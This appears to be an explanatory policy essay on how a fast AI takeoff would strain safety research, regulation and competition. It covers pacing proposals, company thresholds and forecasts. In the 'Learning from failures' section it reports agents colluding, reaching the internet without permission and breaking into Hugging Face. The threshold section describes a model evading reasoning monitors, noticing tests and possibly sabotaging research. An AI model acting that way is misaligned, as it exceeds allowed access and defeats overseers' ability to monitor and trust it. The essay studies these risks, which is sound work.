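In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use history to show how such a pace would affect decisions. They imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. They compare this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower gains in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments.

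Defences may also speed up less than threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Attack and defence are more evenly matched in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital.

### Learning from failures

People have made many technologies safer by studying accidents, which takes time. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

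Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking Congress to require outside testing and public reports of serious incidents. Four months is quick for a legislature, but if AI were advancing at ten times the usual pace, that period would contain more than three years of ordinary progress. The rules would then apply to models very different from the ones that failed.

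People may also become worse at learning from failures as they do less of the research. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that people could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems.

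### Safety research relative to capability research

A fast takeoff is less dangerous if safety research speeds up as much as capability research. If capabilities improve k times as fast and safety research goes m times as fast, developers get m/k times as much safety work done before reaching any given capability.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up safety research. If people do a fifth of the work and continue at human speed, safety research can never go more than five times as fast. If capabilities then improve ten times as fast, developers will get at most half as much safety work done before each new capability as they would have at the old pace. Developers may have to keep the human share of the work high, because AI systems can overlook their own faults.

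OpenAI reports that its documented working time on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026. That increase would not quite keep up if OpenAI's capability progress doubled, as METR found Anthropic's had, although the figure excludes work by AI agents. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

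The amount of extra time needed depends on how hard the remaining safety problems are. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, thinks many years are necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Better forecasts of takeoff speed would not settle this disagreement.

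### The gap between competitors

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival when AI makes its research ten times as fast. The gap then grows by nine months of ordinary progress every month. After three months the gap is 30 months, and it stops growing because the rival reaches the same speed-up. If the rival never got the speed-up, the gap would exceed nine years after a year. If it could copy each advance within a month, the gap would settle at ten months.

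Actual leads are short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. If AI progress were ten times faster than usual, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the usual pace.

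A state might turn such a gap into a decisive military advantage, for instance in cyberwarfare, and a rival that expected this might attack first. When leads are short, pausing out of caution also gives up a larger share of the lead. A company that is three months ahead loses half its lead if it stops for six weeks while its rival carries on. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

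### Whether a soft takeoff is safer

The argument for a soft takeoff is that developers would probably see weak versions of a dangerous behaviour before strong ones, and would have time to correct it. No company or country could easily get so far ahead that the others couldn't restrain it. Governments could try a rule, see how it worked and change it. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking well before it became superhuman at everything else, which would give the public a preview of what was coming.

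Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, disputed part of this in a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. Kokotajlo argued that progress can speed up for everyone while the leader stays the same number of months ahead. Each month of that lead then represents more progress, so a lead that would matter little in an ordinary decade could become decisive even in a takeoff lasting years.

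His argument depends on whether rivals catch up faster as progress gets faster. They might, because when a company sells access to its best model, competitors can use it for research and train their own models on its outputs. AI agents could also speed up spying and reverse engineering. But rivals would lose several of these ways to catch up if a company kept its best models for its own research. A soft takeoff therefore protects the balance of power only if the leading systems, or the ideas behind them, continue to spread.

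*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a different problem. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy workers. It might then favour those companies over voters, who would find it harder to reverse the change. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step may look like a sensible way to save money.

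A soft takeoff gives people more time to change tax, ownership and voting rules while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this, because anyone who kept using slower and more expensive human labour would lose out to competitors. Their account of how people could lose power is plausible, but nobody has measured how close any country is to that outcome. A slow takeoff helps most with dangers that people recognise early and are willing to make sacrifices to avoid. It can leave other dangers in place, such as drift in a model's goals that does not slow its progress.

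### Speed in company safety thresholds

AI companies use assumptions about speed to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model meets the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It meets the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

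OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, the company based the assessment on five tests. The models had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster chip programs, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems.

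OpenAI also lists ways such a model could do harm. It might alter test results, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, and these contributions "may look like ordinary work". This is harder to rule out with Astra, because it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

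A company can reach OpenAI's fivefold pace, or the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", even if the acceleration isn't self-sustaining. Thresholds based on measured pace can also take effect late. If a company has to keep up a fivefold pace for three months to meet the threshold, it will have made 15 months of ordinary progress by then. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier signal, but only if the company can recognise such a system before it has transformed the research.

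### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved sharply earlier during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, all its authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

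Others who take the danger seriously are less sure of the date. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also reports that Christiano, a long-standing defender of soft takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and wants a pause. Naam, by contrast, thinks data from real work at OpenAI and Google already contradict the fastest forecasts.

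Slow preparations have to start early, even if policymakers don't yet know who is right about takeoff speed. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that full automation arrives within a year, and a safeguard takes 18 months to set up. In the fast case, even a government that starts today will be at least six months late unless it can speed up some of the work, and one that waits for proof will be later still.

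### The debate over pacing

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

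Amodei announced Anthropic's own first steps on 30 November. The company has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company and to let a qualified agency extend it.

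He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period effectively sets a minimum generation time, but research can continue with the previous model during the wait. Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. So did Gould and Bostock in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
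|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
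| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A six-week delay to a training run gains so little time because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and the run can use whatever researchers find in the meantime. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model. But his figures assume that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. All the estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

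The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the plan's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, he reasons, six waits would add at most 12 weeks. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the original training date, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". He worries about the officials who would control the brake, and about established companies writing rules that keep out new ones.

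Competition with China limits how much an American slowdown can achieve. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he rejects a complete pause. But if the American lead is six to 12 months, the United States would lose it by slowing down on its own enough to gain the "year or two" he wants. Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

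In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

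The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill at once, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects full automation of AI research.

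### Ball's warning against policy built on fear

Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI but speaks for himself, argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the debate has confused weak recursion with strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when blacksmiths used iron tools to make more iron or railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never happened, and Ball sees almost no sign of it in the data from Anthropic and OpenAI.

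Ball supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but he fears that alarm about strong recursion will produce rules against ordinary uses of AI in research. He compares this to a climate movement that began by opposing carbon emissions and came to oppose energy use in general. Restrictions could hold back medicine and materials science. They could also make AI less safe, because companies use AI to monitor their agents, defend their networks and study alignment.

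Ball's distinction helps to identify what a law should forbid, but it doesn't measure speed. A company whose staff still set every goal could improve its models ten times as fast as before, and the public would have as little time to adapt as if AI had set the goals. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has seen, and substantially greater risks, though his main objection is to banning it.

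### Precautions that make sense at either speed

Ball, Amodei and Lifland disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be, but all three support placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and making companies disclose serious incidents. These measures would improve ordinary regulation in a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, they may be the only way for a government to learn of it in time to respond, because companies use their strongest models internally first. Requiring companies to report their generation times would serve the same purpose.

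Security is also useful at any takeoff speed, as are monitoring agents and isolating the most dangerous experiments. A company's caution does little to protect anyone if others can steal its model's weights, and a fast takeoff makes each theft worth more. These safeguards cost money and are somewhat inconvenient, but people would want them even if AI progress slowed down next year.

Preparations that take years need to start before an intelligence explosion does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends emergency plans, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and tools that would let countries verify an agreement to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse add measures against the concentration of power, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They also want AI tools that help people make collective decisions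 to be ready before progress speeds up. Fist and Khan call for "low-regret" policies of this kind, which would have little downside if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

Some of these precautions also address the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Governments could require their own AI systems to obey the law. They could also publish key information about how those systems behave and give citizens a way to challenge unlawful uses. A waiting period between models would do little to prevent this loss, since people could lose influence through systems that already exist.

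A waiting period does less harm than a general pause if takeoff turns out to be soft. In the extreme case where no research can proceed without the newest model, a 60-day wait makes a six-month generation about a third longer but triples the length of a one-month generation. The rule would therefore slow development most when generations are very short. A long pause, or a limit on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, would postpone medical and economic benefits even if no explosion was coming. These measures are much easier to justify if a hard takeoff is likely.

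Governments could prepare the stricter measures now and apply them only if the evidence worsened. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests this approach in general terms, but warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. The trigger for these measures also has to allow for delay. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles every six months, and officials need three months to measure it and three more to act. For a limit to apply by the time progress is four times as fast as usual, they have to set the trigger at twice the usual pace. METR thinks Anthropic has already reached that pace.
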